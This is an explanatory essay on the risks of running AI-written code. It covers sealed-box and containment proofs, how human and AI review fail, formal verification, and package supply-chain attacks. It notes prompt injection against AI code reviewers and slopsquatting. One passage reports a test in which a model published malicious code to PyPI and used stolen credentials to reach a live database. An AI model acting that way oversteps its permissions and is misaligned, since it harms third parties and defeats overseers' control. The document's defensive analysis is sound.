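BoMAI runs on a computer without a network connection, in a sealed room with one human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode before the operator can leave, and any remaining steps earn no reward. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward within the current episode, and it can influence the outside world only through the operator, who leaves after those rewards are fixed. Seizing power outside the room would therefore come too late to increase its reward.

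The paper points out a gap in the argument. A computer stores rewards in memory, and memory can change. BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is the number in a certain memory cell, and that it could trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the cell. If nobody had ever tampered with the memory, that belief would fit all past experience as well as the true one.

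To make the false belief unlikely, BoMAI gives a lower starting probability to world-models that need more memory during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies that probability by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the probability it would otherwise have. A model that tracks events outside the room during an episode should need more memory than one that treats the outside as frozen.

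The proof rests on two main assumptions:

- Prior support. The true description of the world must be among the candidates that BoMAI considers, and so must the true behaviour of a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions while it learns. Meeting this condition means simulating the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call their algorithm "wildly intractable".
- Space requirements. Any sufficiently accurate world-model in which rewards depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions set off must use more memory than the true one. As preliminary evidence they compared ten simple control tasks and found that larger environments generally went with larger networks. That is only loosely related to the assumption, and they say themselves that it does not settle the matter.

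Given both, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would. The probability that it also eventually settles on harmless world-models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The theorem does not establish how many episodes this takes, and the paper offers only informal reasons for optimism about the period before then.

A chat window resembles the sealed room in that a person stands between the text and the world. But a chat user runs the script, watches what happens and pastes the error message back into the same conversation, so the model's later replies depend on what its earlier ones did outside. The proof depends on there being no such feedback. To imitate BoMAI, the user would have to close the conversation for good before running anything, which would rule out most debugging. The two assumptions also concern an idealised reasoner. A language model does not weigh every computable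 world-model, it was not trained with this kind of memory penalty, and nobody has shown that its goals are limited to the current conversation.

Cohen and colleagues also write, "Having a human in the loop is not a safety measure." The operator is there because some tasks need a human to judge the result. BoMAI's safety would come from the door and the timing of the rewards, and the operator's judgement adds little. An operator who tries to reward good answers will in practice reward convincing ones, which are correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a later episode to ask for the best argument that an earlier proposal will fail. A chat user can do something similar by giving a script to a fresh conversation and asking what is wrong with it, though the second answer needs judging too.

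### What the undecidability proof rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, proves that no software that checks programs before they run can be right about every program. We therefore can't rely on such a checker alone and leave the model's incentives as they are. The proof builds on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

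The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a checker that takes any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running that program would harm people.
2. Take any program T with input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes. If T runs forever, the harmful part never starts.
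4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every T, so the checker cannot exist.

The paper defines containment as blocking a program if it would cause harm and allowing it otherwise, which requires a checker that can tell the two cases apart. It also assumes that a superintelligent system could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Under those conditions, perfect containment is impossible to compute.

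The theorem applies only to a checker that must handle all programs. People can often still establish that a particular program is safe. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but also observes that they can verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program line by line and control it completely.

A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size, for a very simple kind of computer, that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers at every size. The 2016 version of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* noted that researchers still could not analyze about 40 programs with only five states, and took this as a sign of how hard it would be to inspect a superintelligence. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

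An imperfect checker can still be useful if it approves only programs it can prove harmless and blocks the rest. It never lets a harmful program through, but it also blocks many good ones. It therefore fails the paper's definition of containment, though a careful user might accept that. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, works this way on restricted kinds of program, and the paper mentions train scheduling as one use. The paper argues that such methods cannot help with a superintelligence that deals with the whole world. That is plausible, but a script that renames photographs has a much narrower task. Limits on a running program require even less foresight, because a user can shut it down after ten seconds without predicting whether it would ever stop.

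Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the part of the result that relies on Rice's theorem, under which every non-trivial property of what a program computes is undecidable. The theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's inputs and outputs, and Fox argues that containment depends on more than those. Two programs may give identical answers while one of them briefly writes a secret into memory that an observer can read. Only the other is contained, so Rice's theorem does not settle whether containment is decidable. This argument seems right for leaks of that sort, which resemble Lampson's covert channels. But Fox accepts that the problem is undecidable if containment concerns outputs alone, and expects it to be undecidable on the broader definition too, partly because people playing the AI in boxing games have talked their way out.

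The practical lesson for someone at a terminal is to ask for things that are easy to check. Instead of a script, the owner of the photographs could ask the model for a two-column table of old and new file names. She could then apply it with a short renaming tool that she already trusts and that accepts only file names in that folder. The table might hold as many bits as a long program, but the worst it can do is give the pictures the wrong names, and she can undo even that if the tool doesn't overwrite files.

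### What it costs

Hand copying adds about a minute for the photographs, but far more for the long tasks that agents now handle. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, measures these tasks by time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

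Suppose a 27-hour task takes an agent 500 tool calls, which is an invented but reasonable number. At a minute each, a person would spend more than eight hours copying them by hand. If the model has an even chance of success, she can expect to save about thirteen and a half hours of skilled work, so copying would use up over half of the gain, even without counting the time she spends reading. She would also have to stay at the computer, while the user of an agent could do something else. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI researchers are spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, and no one person could copy that volume of work by hand.

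Hand copying may also keep a user from benefiting from the improvements that developers now work hardest on. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures centred on programming and mathematics, but found no acceleration on a benchmark that gives models no external tools. It suggests that recent training has not focused on working without tools, but cautions that it had too little earlier data to detect a change reliably.

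Copying by hand slows defenders too. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through its 17,000 logged events and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. A responder limited to a chat window could have pasted in many events at a time, but would have struggled to match the speed of the attack.

Other figures suggest that hand copying takes away less than the long time horizons imply, because people are still involved in most serious work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports Google DeepMind's October finding that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A rule that a person must take part in every change would therefore have altered only about one change in eight. But hand copying requires much more human work than such a rule. A developer can steer a change by writing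 two sentences and checking the result, while the agent runs the tests forty times in between. Without the agent's direct access, she would have to copy text by hand between the model and the computer for each of those runs.

The gap between agents and people also varies by task. Udinmwen cites OpenAI's figures that agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful. For work like this, a person has to read and rethink the output anyway, so copying it by hand adds little effort. Hand copying holds the model back most on tasks where a machine can check each attempt and the model improves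 by trying again. Agents have also advanced fastest on these tasks.

A user can recover much of the time lost to copying by asking for fewer, longer scripts. Each script then does more once she runs it, and she has more to read before running it.

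## How well people inspect code before they use it

Reading a script protects the user only if she stays attentive and knows enough to recognise a problem. Psychologists have studied failures of attention since the Second World War, mostly in radar operators, radiologists and baggage screeners. Good measurements of programmers are scarcer, and few count how much harmful code readers miss.

### Why attention fails

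In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its rare double jumps. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more gradually after that, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that half of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes of a task.

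The result does not apply directly to code, because a jump of the clock hand lasts only a moment, while a script stays on the screen until its reader moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for X-ray images. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* adds that many laboratory vigilance tasks are boring and undemanding, unlike much office work. The clock test is probably more like watching an agent's commands scroll past than like reading a script at one's own pace.

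People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect is more directly relevant to reading scripts, because it occurs even when people can look for as long as they like. Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

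*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. It found a large change in how much evidence people wanted before they reported a target, but no reliable change in how well they could tell targets from other objects. The first change was larger in experiments where people learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback nearly always confirms that there was nothing to find. Laboratory experiments may therefore overstate the effect for jobs in which people seldom learn of their mistakes. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may reflect publication bias.

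Why people miss rare targets is not settled. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention rather than to a change in how much evidence people demand. Either could make someone who has pasted two hundred harmless scripts in a row more likely to miss a harmful one. Each script that ran without visible trouble also gave her feedback, but a script that did its damage quietly would have given her the same feedback.

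Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. It was right for the first ten images, to build up trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The radiologists rated this share of the images correctly:

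| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI product did not exist, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate, so these figures are weak evidence of how often radiologists err in practice. They do show how much a trusted suggestion can influence an expert who has the evidence in front of her.

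A trial with chatbot advice found a smaller effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and criticise such tools, diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians whose recommendations had no planted errors scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations had planted errors in three of the six cases.

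Other studies, of clinicians using AI, had mixed results. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings strongly swayed inexperienced scan readers but had no effect on very experienced ones, though the study had only nine readers. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that its participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice of any kind. Expertise seems to help, but chat users often lack it. Many ask a model for a script because they could not write it themselves.

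### What readers of code find and miss

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed programs that developers had written and reviewed during a training course. Developers who read faster found a smaller share of the defects, even after allowing for differences in ability. The study supports a limit of 200 lines an hour. Developers who read at that pace or slower found somewhat more than half of the defects in their code. At 200 lines an hour, the twelve-line photograph script would take almost four minutes to read.

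The amount of code under review also seems to affect how well people inspect it, though the evidence is weaker. In 2006 SmartBear, a company that sells review software, published an analysis of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. Reviewers found fewer defects per line once a review covered more than 200 to 400 lines. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so part of the drop could be because the large changes were simpler.

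Security flaws are harder to find than ordinary bugs because code with a security flaw usually does what its user wanted. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably better. In *Less Is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues ran an online experiment with 150 participants and found that asking reviewers to look for security problems made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. A security checklist added no significant improvement. A user can apply this by asking what a script could delete or send, instead of whether it looks right.

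In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to write secure code and then judge it. Each developer did two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without any AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program count the unread messages in a Gmail account. The developers were told beforehand that their code would be assessed for security.

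Copilot helped developers get the code working. On the harder Gmail task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot succeeded, compared with 10 of the 22 without it, and they took 23 minutes on average instead of 62. But nobody in either group produced a fully secure implementation. Only four of the 44 developers said their solution was insecure after the connection task, and only seven did after the Gmail task.

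"Fully secure" was a demanding standard, and the study tested how developers write code, not how they review someone else's. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, which is well behind current models. For a reader of pasted code, the most useful detail is that all 44 developers left out the check that the server's certificate belongs to the server they meant to reach. Without that check, an attacker can pose as the server. Nothing in such a program looks wrong, so a reader can spot the omission only if she already knows the check should be there.

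Reviewers may also become more lenient with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the earlier and later halves of their reviews. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of a person's reviews and the last. Over the same months, the approval rate for code written by humans fell in the same projects.

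Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers approved more code and commented less because they became habituated as their workload grew, but they didn't measure the code's quality. The agents received updates during the study, so their code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and leave less to comment on. The median time to review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because the code waited longer in a queue. Reviewers who were studying it more closely would presumably have commented more.

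Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a seemingly opposite trend. The share of accepted agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual level for human-written changes. This finding is compatible with that of Yu and colleagues, because teams can review more changes while each reviewer looks less closely, although Agarwal and colleagues present it as a disagreement. They also warn that such results can reverse with reasonable choices in the analysis, such as whether to count a developer who checks her own agent's work as a reviewer.

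Because of that instability, they turned to what programmers write about review. They collected 38,709 blog posts and discussion threads, had a language model label a random sample of 3,100, and identified by hand the causes the writers proposed. In the most common account, agents produce code faster than people can read it, so reviewers begin to skim. Polished code makes this worse, and one writer remarks that polish "can lower the reviewer's guard". Writers also complain that nobody can explain why the code is the way it is, since no human had a reason for writing it that way. Reviewers who distrust AI code on principle read more closely and more slowly.

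These posts are opinions, some from companies that sell review tools, and a model may have written some of them. They fit the psychology of automation bias well, but that is mild support at best, because the writers may have already heard of it.

### Clicking "allow" and pasting a script

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of the company's coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic gave a similar figure, 97%, when it changed the agent's default. The company says that the more approvals people see, the less attention they pay to each.

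An approval rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests users miss. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. A user who approves 93% refuses 7,000, which might include all of the harmful ones or none. A reviewer who refused every harmful request and nothing else would approve 99.9%. People also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to safety. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 65% had stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. To measure how many harmful requests get past users, researchers would have to plant some and count the approvals.

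The survey gives better evidence of inattention because developers answered direct questions about it. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the rest was 67%, which was not significantly different. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to say they often approved actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who had not). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much each person used agents. All of these figures are self-reported, and the respondents were not a representative sample.

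Permission prompts often give a careful user little information to judge by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the file contains. The paper examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

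Pasting code from a chat differs from clicking to approve an agent's requests, and most of the differences favour the chat user. A chat-only model can't write a setup.py to disk, so any program it gives her to run has to appear in the window, unless that program downloads more code. She handles perhaps twenty scripts in a day instead of hundreds of approval prompts. Copying takes a few seconds in which she might read, and a chat window has no "always allow" button. On the other hand, each script is longer than a typical command, she asked for it and is waiting to use it, and often no prompt asks whether she is sure. Overall, these differences suggest that she would read somewhat more closely, but this is an inference and not a measurement. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found no earlier study of how developers decide on an agent's individual requests, and so none that compared those decisions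 with pasting.

Anthropic found that experienced users let the agent act without asking for approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted it more often while it worked. This suits long tasks, where the direction of the work is easier to judge than a single command. But the user must be technical and attentive enough to notice the agent going off course, which Anthropic expects to get harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once. An interruption also comes after some commands have run, whereas declining to paste a script prevents all of its effects.

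### What a catch rate means over many scripts

Even good inspection fails often enough to matter once there are several harmful items. If a reader catches each one with probability p, and the catches are independent, the chance that at least one of n harmful items gets past her is

1 − pⁿ

With a 90% catch rate and ten harmful items, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With a 70% catch rate it is 97%.

If one item in 1,000 is harmful, a user will see about 10,000 items before meeting ten harmful ones. Someone who pastes 20 scripts a day would take 500 working days, or roughly two years, to see that many, while someone who answers 200 permission prompts a day would take ten weeks.

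If all ten items use the same trick, assuming independence overstates the chance that any get through but understates the chance that all do. A reader who recognises the trick will catch every item, so the chance that anything gets through falls towards 10%, but a reader who misses it will let all ten through.

False alarms can also far outnumber real ones. Suppose the reader also flags 5% of harmless scripts. Out of 100,000 scripts, 100 are harmful, and she flags 90 of them, along with 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of her 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are real. Even if she caught every harmful script, the share would be just under 2%.

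She would therefore investigate about 56 alarms for each real one. After forty false alarms, most people would check the next one less carefully. For half of the alarms to be real, she would have to cut her false alarms from 5% of harmless scripts to about 0.09%. The same arithmetic applies to an automatic checker, so a tool that catches nearly everything can still be useless if it raises too many false alarms.

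### Smaller pieces, rest and second readers

If people read well for about half an hour at 200 lines an hour, one sitting should cover about 100 lines. Asking the model for short scripts that each do one thing keeps the reading within that limit. It also makes odd lines easier to notice, because a reader who knows that a script should only rename files can easily see that it opens a network connection. But shorter scripts do not reduce the total amount of reading, and they require more copying than longer ones. A user who keeps dividing scripts ends up approving single commands all day, much like the user of an agent. Someone who reads each script separately may also miss harm that depends on two scripts together.

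Wu and colleagues found that one habit, inspecting diffs (displays of the lines a change adds or removes), was associated with closer attention. Developers who did this less often approved destructive commands, or three other risky types of action, without reviewing them closely. Careful people may simply be more likely to do both. Still, a user revising an existing script can easily ask for only the changed lines, which leaves much less to read.

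Breaks are easy to add and probably help, although the evidence for them comes from tasks more like the clock test than like reading code. Telling people to take longer may not work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the tendency to miss rare targets "particularly stubborn", and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce it, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with many targets and feedback, which also raised false alarms.

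A company could imitate those bursts by planting harmful examples among the code its staff review and telling them afterwards what they missed. It would also learn how often they miss harmful code, which it can't learn from approval figures. A person working alone can't surprise herself this way. Planting examples may also work no better than simpler methods. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve detection compared with having a second person read the scans.

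Second readers help most when they work separately and have different strengths. If two readers each catch 90% of harmful items and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. The chance that at least one of ten harmful items passes is then about 10%, compared with 65% for one reader. If each catches only 70%, the chance is still 61%, compared with 97% for one. But real readers tend to overlook the same things. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, all 44 developers left out the same check, so a second developer would have added little. Each reader may also check less carefully because she knows that the other will look.

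### Handing the reading to another model

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that most code changes no longer need human review and that agents should review them instead. A model does not get tired, and it can consider the whole project and its history while a person looks at one screen. Agents also write far more code than people can read, so requiring human approval for every change either delays the work or becomes a formality. Monperrus thinks it usually becomes a formality and gives false assurance. People would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which someone must be legally accountable.

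The criticism of human review is the strongest part of Monperrus's argument. It fits most of the evidence above, and 69% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agree that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agents. The case that agents can take over is weaker. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies heavily on how well agents fix known bugs, whereas a reviewer has to find problems that nobody has pointed out. Some practitioners in the sample by Agarwal and colleagues report that automated reviewers find real defects, while others report that they concentrate on style and miss faults that show up only under load.

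Monperrus considers two objections to having language models review code. A model may silently approve code in cases where a person would admit being unsure, and a model that reviews code from its own family may share the blind spots that produced the flaw. To address silent approvals, Monperrus proposes using several independent reviewers, preferably built on different models, and training them to admit uncertainty. Using different models would also help with shared blind spots, though they learn from much of the same public code. Prompt injection is another problem, because an attacker could tell the reviewing model, in a code comment, that a security team has already approved the file.

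Mousavi and colleagues tested a simple form of AI review by returning to the Copilot conversations they still had and asking it to improve the code according to security best practices. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code allowed an outdated encryption standard, but supplied the missing server check in only 42% of cases. On the Gmail task, it did not mention several of the flaws. Today's models would surely do better, but a user who saw the encryption fixed might still assume that the review had covered everything. One developer in the study asked Copilot for a security review, received useful advice and did not act on it.

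Current checkers are good but far from perfect. The automated check in Anthropic's coding agent catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Again assuming independence, it has an 84% chance of missing at least one of ten such actions. An AI reviewer can also make human readers worse at spotting problems. Someone who reads a script after a model has marked it as safe is in much the same position as the radiologists who saw a suggested rating.

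Changing how the tool presents its verdict may reduce that risk. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT that contained planted errors in half of the cases. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and, for each case, a coloured light based on ratings from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. A programmer could similarly get confidence ratings for a script from two other models and read most carefully where the ratings differ.

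Someone who pastes scripts would do well to have a second model check each one before she reads it, because the check takes a minute and costs almost nothing. Asking what the script changes, deletes and sends, as well as whether it is safe, gives her specific claims to compare with the text. Letting the model replace her own reading is reasonable when tests or a backup would expose and undo a mistake. It is a poor choice for a command that wipes a disk or sends out private files, because the damage from a single missed problem would be permanent.

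### Proofs that a machine checks

Mathematicians can rely on a proof that nobody has read by having a computer check it. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), the newsletter Understanding AI reports that Levent Alpöge used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 85,000 hours to read it, or more than 40 years of full-time work. The communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, took a day to run several independent checks and certify the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

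This works because checking a proof in Lean requires no judgement. Each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a fairly small program called the kernel applies those rules in the same way to line 16,000,000 as to line 1. It does not matter who wrote the steps, whether they are elegant or whether the author meant to deceive. People have to trust the kernel, but they can examine it once and write independent versions of it, then use the same programs for every later proof.

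People must still read the statement that the proof establishes. The Riemann hypothesis is short, and says that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from a known series of trivial ones, has a real part of one half. Readers must also check that the definitions behind the statement mean what mathematicians mean by them, because if somebody had defined the function wrongly, the kernel would still accept a valid proof of a different theorem. Finally, they must check that the proof adds no assumptions, which they can do by having Lean list the ones the theorem depends on.

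Formal verification applies the same method to software. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of code behave as a mathematical description requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and the project took around 20 person-years. AI has already made proofs like this much less work to produce, and it may soon be normal to ask a model for a program and a proof that the program is correct.

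Proving code correct requires a precise description of what "correct" means, called a formal specification, and most software has none. Writing one for the photograph script is harder than it looks. Suppose the user asks for a proof that every file in the folder will have a date in its name when the script finishes. A script that deletes all four hundred photographs would pass, because an empty folder contains no file without a date. She would have to add that the folder holds as many files as before, that their contents are the same, that each date matches its picture and that nothing outside the folder has changed. The specification would then be about as long as the script, in a language fewer people can read, and a mistake in it would be as easy to overlook as a mistake in the code.

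Proof is therefore worth the effort where the statement to be proved is much shorter than the work behind it and many people will depend on the result. A file compression program is a good candidate, because one line can state that unpacking returns exactly what went in. A filter that must never let a certain kind of message through is another. For a twelve-line script that someone will run once on her own laptop, reading the code and having a backup is usually less trouble than proving it correct.

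## Effects that pasted code does not show

A reader can understand every line of a script and still be wrong about what it will do. Most lines call other software, such as the operating system, Python's standard library or a third-party package. The result depends on that software, the files already in the folder and the account that runs the script, none of which the chat window shows.

### Ten lines that tidy a folder

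The Python program below sorts a Downloads folder into subfolders by file type, so PDF files go into a folder called "pdf". It uses no outside packages, never connects to the internet and contains no command to delete anything.

```python
import shutil
from pathlib import Path
folder = Path.home() / "Downloads"
for item in list(folder.iterdir()):
    if item.is_file():
        kind = item.suffix.lstrip(".").lower() or "other"
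        target = folder / kind
        target.mkdir(exist_ok=True)
        shutil.move(item, target / item.name)
print("Done")
```

| Line | What it appears to do | What else it touches |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Loads two standard parts of Python | Python looks in the script's own folder first. If the user saved the script in Downloads and a file named shutil.py is there, Python runs that file instead. |
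| 3 | Picks the Downloads folder | The folder belongs to whoever runs the script. If a cloud service syncs it, the changes also reach the user's other devices. |
| 4 | Lists the contents | The list includes hidden files, unfinished downloads and possibly the script itself. |
| 5 | Skips subfolders | It doesn't skip links to files stored elsewhere, and moving a link can break it. |
| 6–7 | Works out the type of each file | It goes by the name alone, so a program that someone renamed to end in .txt joins the text files. |
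| 8 | Makes a subfolder if there is none | If a file already has that name, the script stops with an error, leaving the folder half sorted. |
| 9 | Moves the file | It replaces any file with the same name in the subfolder, without warning. |
| 10 | Reports success | It keeps no list of what it moved, so undoing the work is slow. |

Line 9 is only a move command, but it can destroy a file by overwriting it. Suppose a bank's website names every monthly statement statement.pdf. The browser would normally add a number to February's file if January's were still in the same folder, but the script has already moved January's to a subfolder, so February's keeps the same name. The next time the script runs, February's statement replaces January's. The first run would usually go well, because the subfolders are new and empty.

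A reader has to know what Python's move function does when the destination file already exists to predict this, and the line doesn't show it. She could ask the model for a version that skips any file whose name is already in use and prints each move.

### Permissions and credentials

The script also runs with all the user's permissions. On a programmer's laptop, that often lets it read server login keys, access tokens (strings that work like passwords) in settings files, and the data that keeps a browser logged in. The ten lines use none of this, but one more line could, probably without another permission prompt.

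A command's effect also depends on where it runs. A command to delete everything in "the current folder" looks the same whether the terminal is in a scratch folder or in her documents. Checking the location first prevents her from deleting the wrong files. Running scripts from a separate account with few permissions protects the credentials, as long as she doesn't keep copies of them there.

### Installing a package runs its code

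Longer scripts usually rely on packages, which are bundles of other people's code that a program loads by name. Programmers mostly get them from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A chat model often puts an install command above its script. The reader sees one package name, but that package may contain thousands of lines of code and install a dozen other packages.

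Installing a package can run its code immediately, before the user's own program uses it. In March 2026 attackers used a stolen access token to publish altered versions of LiteLLM, a popular package for connecting programs to language models. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the malware ran on installation, collected credentials and files, and sent them to an outside server. People and automated systems downloaded the altered versions more than 119,000 times in the two hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Reading the install command carefully would not have helped, because it correctly named a genuine package.

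Willison (2026) quotes the check that confirmed the attack. Callum McMahon, a developer, inspected the package in an isolated container with help from Claude and found a startup file that launched a hidden program. Python processes such files every time it starts, so the code can run again later even if the user's script never imports the package. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mflux-Streamlit package* (2026) describes a June attack that used the same method on a different package. Its startup file downloaded further software and stole GitHub and Amazon cloud credentials.

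A case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 shows how quickly strangers' machines can run a new package. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to break into an invented company, in one of the tests that had internet access by mistake. It found that the company's setup instructions for staff included installing a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account. After failing to get a phone number, it signed up with a free disposable email address and published malicious code under that package's name.

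The package was public for about an hour, and Anthropic reports that 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in that time. On at least one of them, installing the package was enough to run the hidden code. Anthropic later said it believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to inspect them, so the case is poor evidence of how many ordinary developers would have installed the package. It is still good evidence that installing a package can run its code. The package also collected working credentials from one of the sandboxes, and the model used them to get into the security company's live database.

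### Names that a model invented

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Usually the install command just fails. But an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent, register one and wait for people to install it. This attack is called "slopsquatting", a name that Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, traces to a conversation with Seth Larson in April 2025, though a security researcher had documented the attack in 2023.

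In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the packages those samples needed against lists of real ones. Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

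An attacker needs invented package names that come up repeatedly, and many did. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each one ten times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%.

Newer models do better than that overall average, though no better than the best models of 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, and the one open-weight model was no longer an outlier. On average, about one answer in 38 contained an invented name. The models did not look packages up, so a chat that checks them on the web might well invent fewer names.

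The five models had 104 invented package names in common, so registering just one of these could reach users of every model. Attackers have taken little advantage of invented names so far. Of 2,282 such names, people registered 25 within about six months, and Churilov could confirm malware in only one. Most of the other packages were never inspected, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names once used for malware that the registries later removed.

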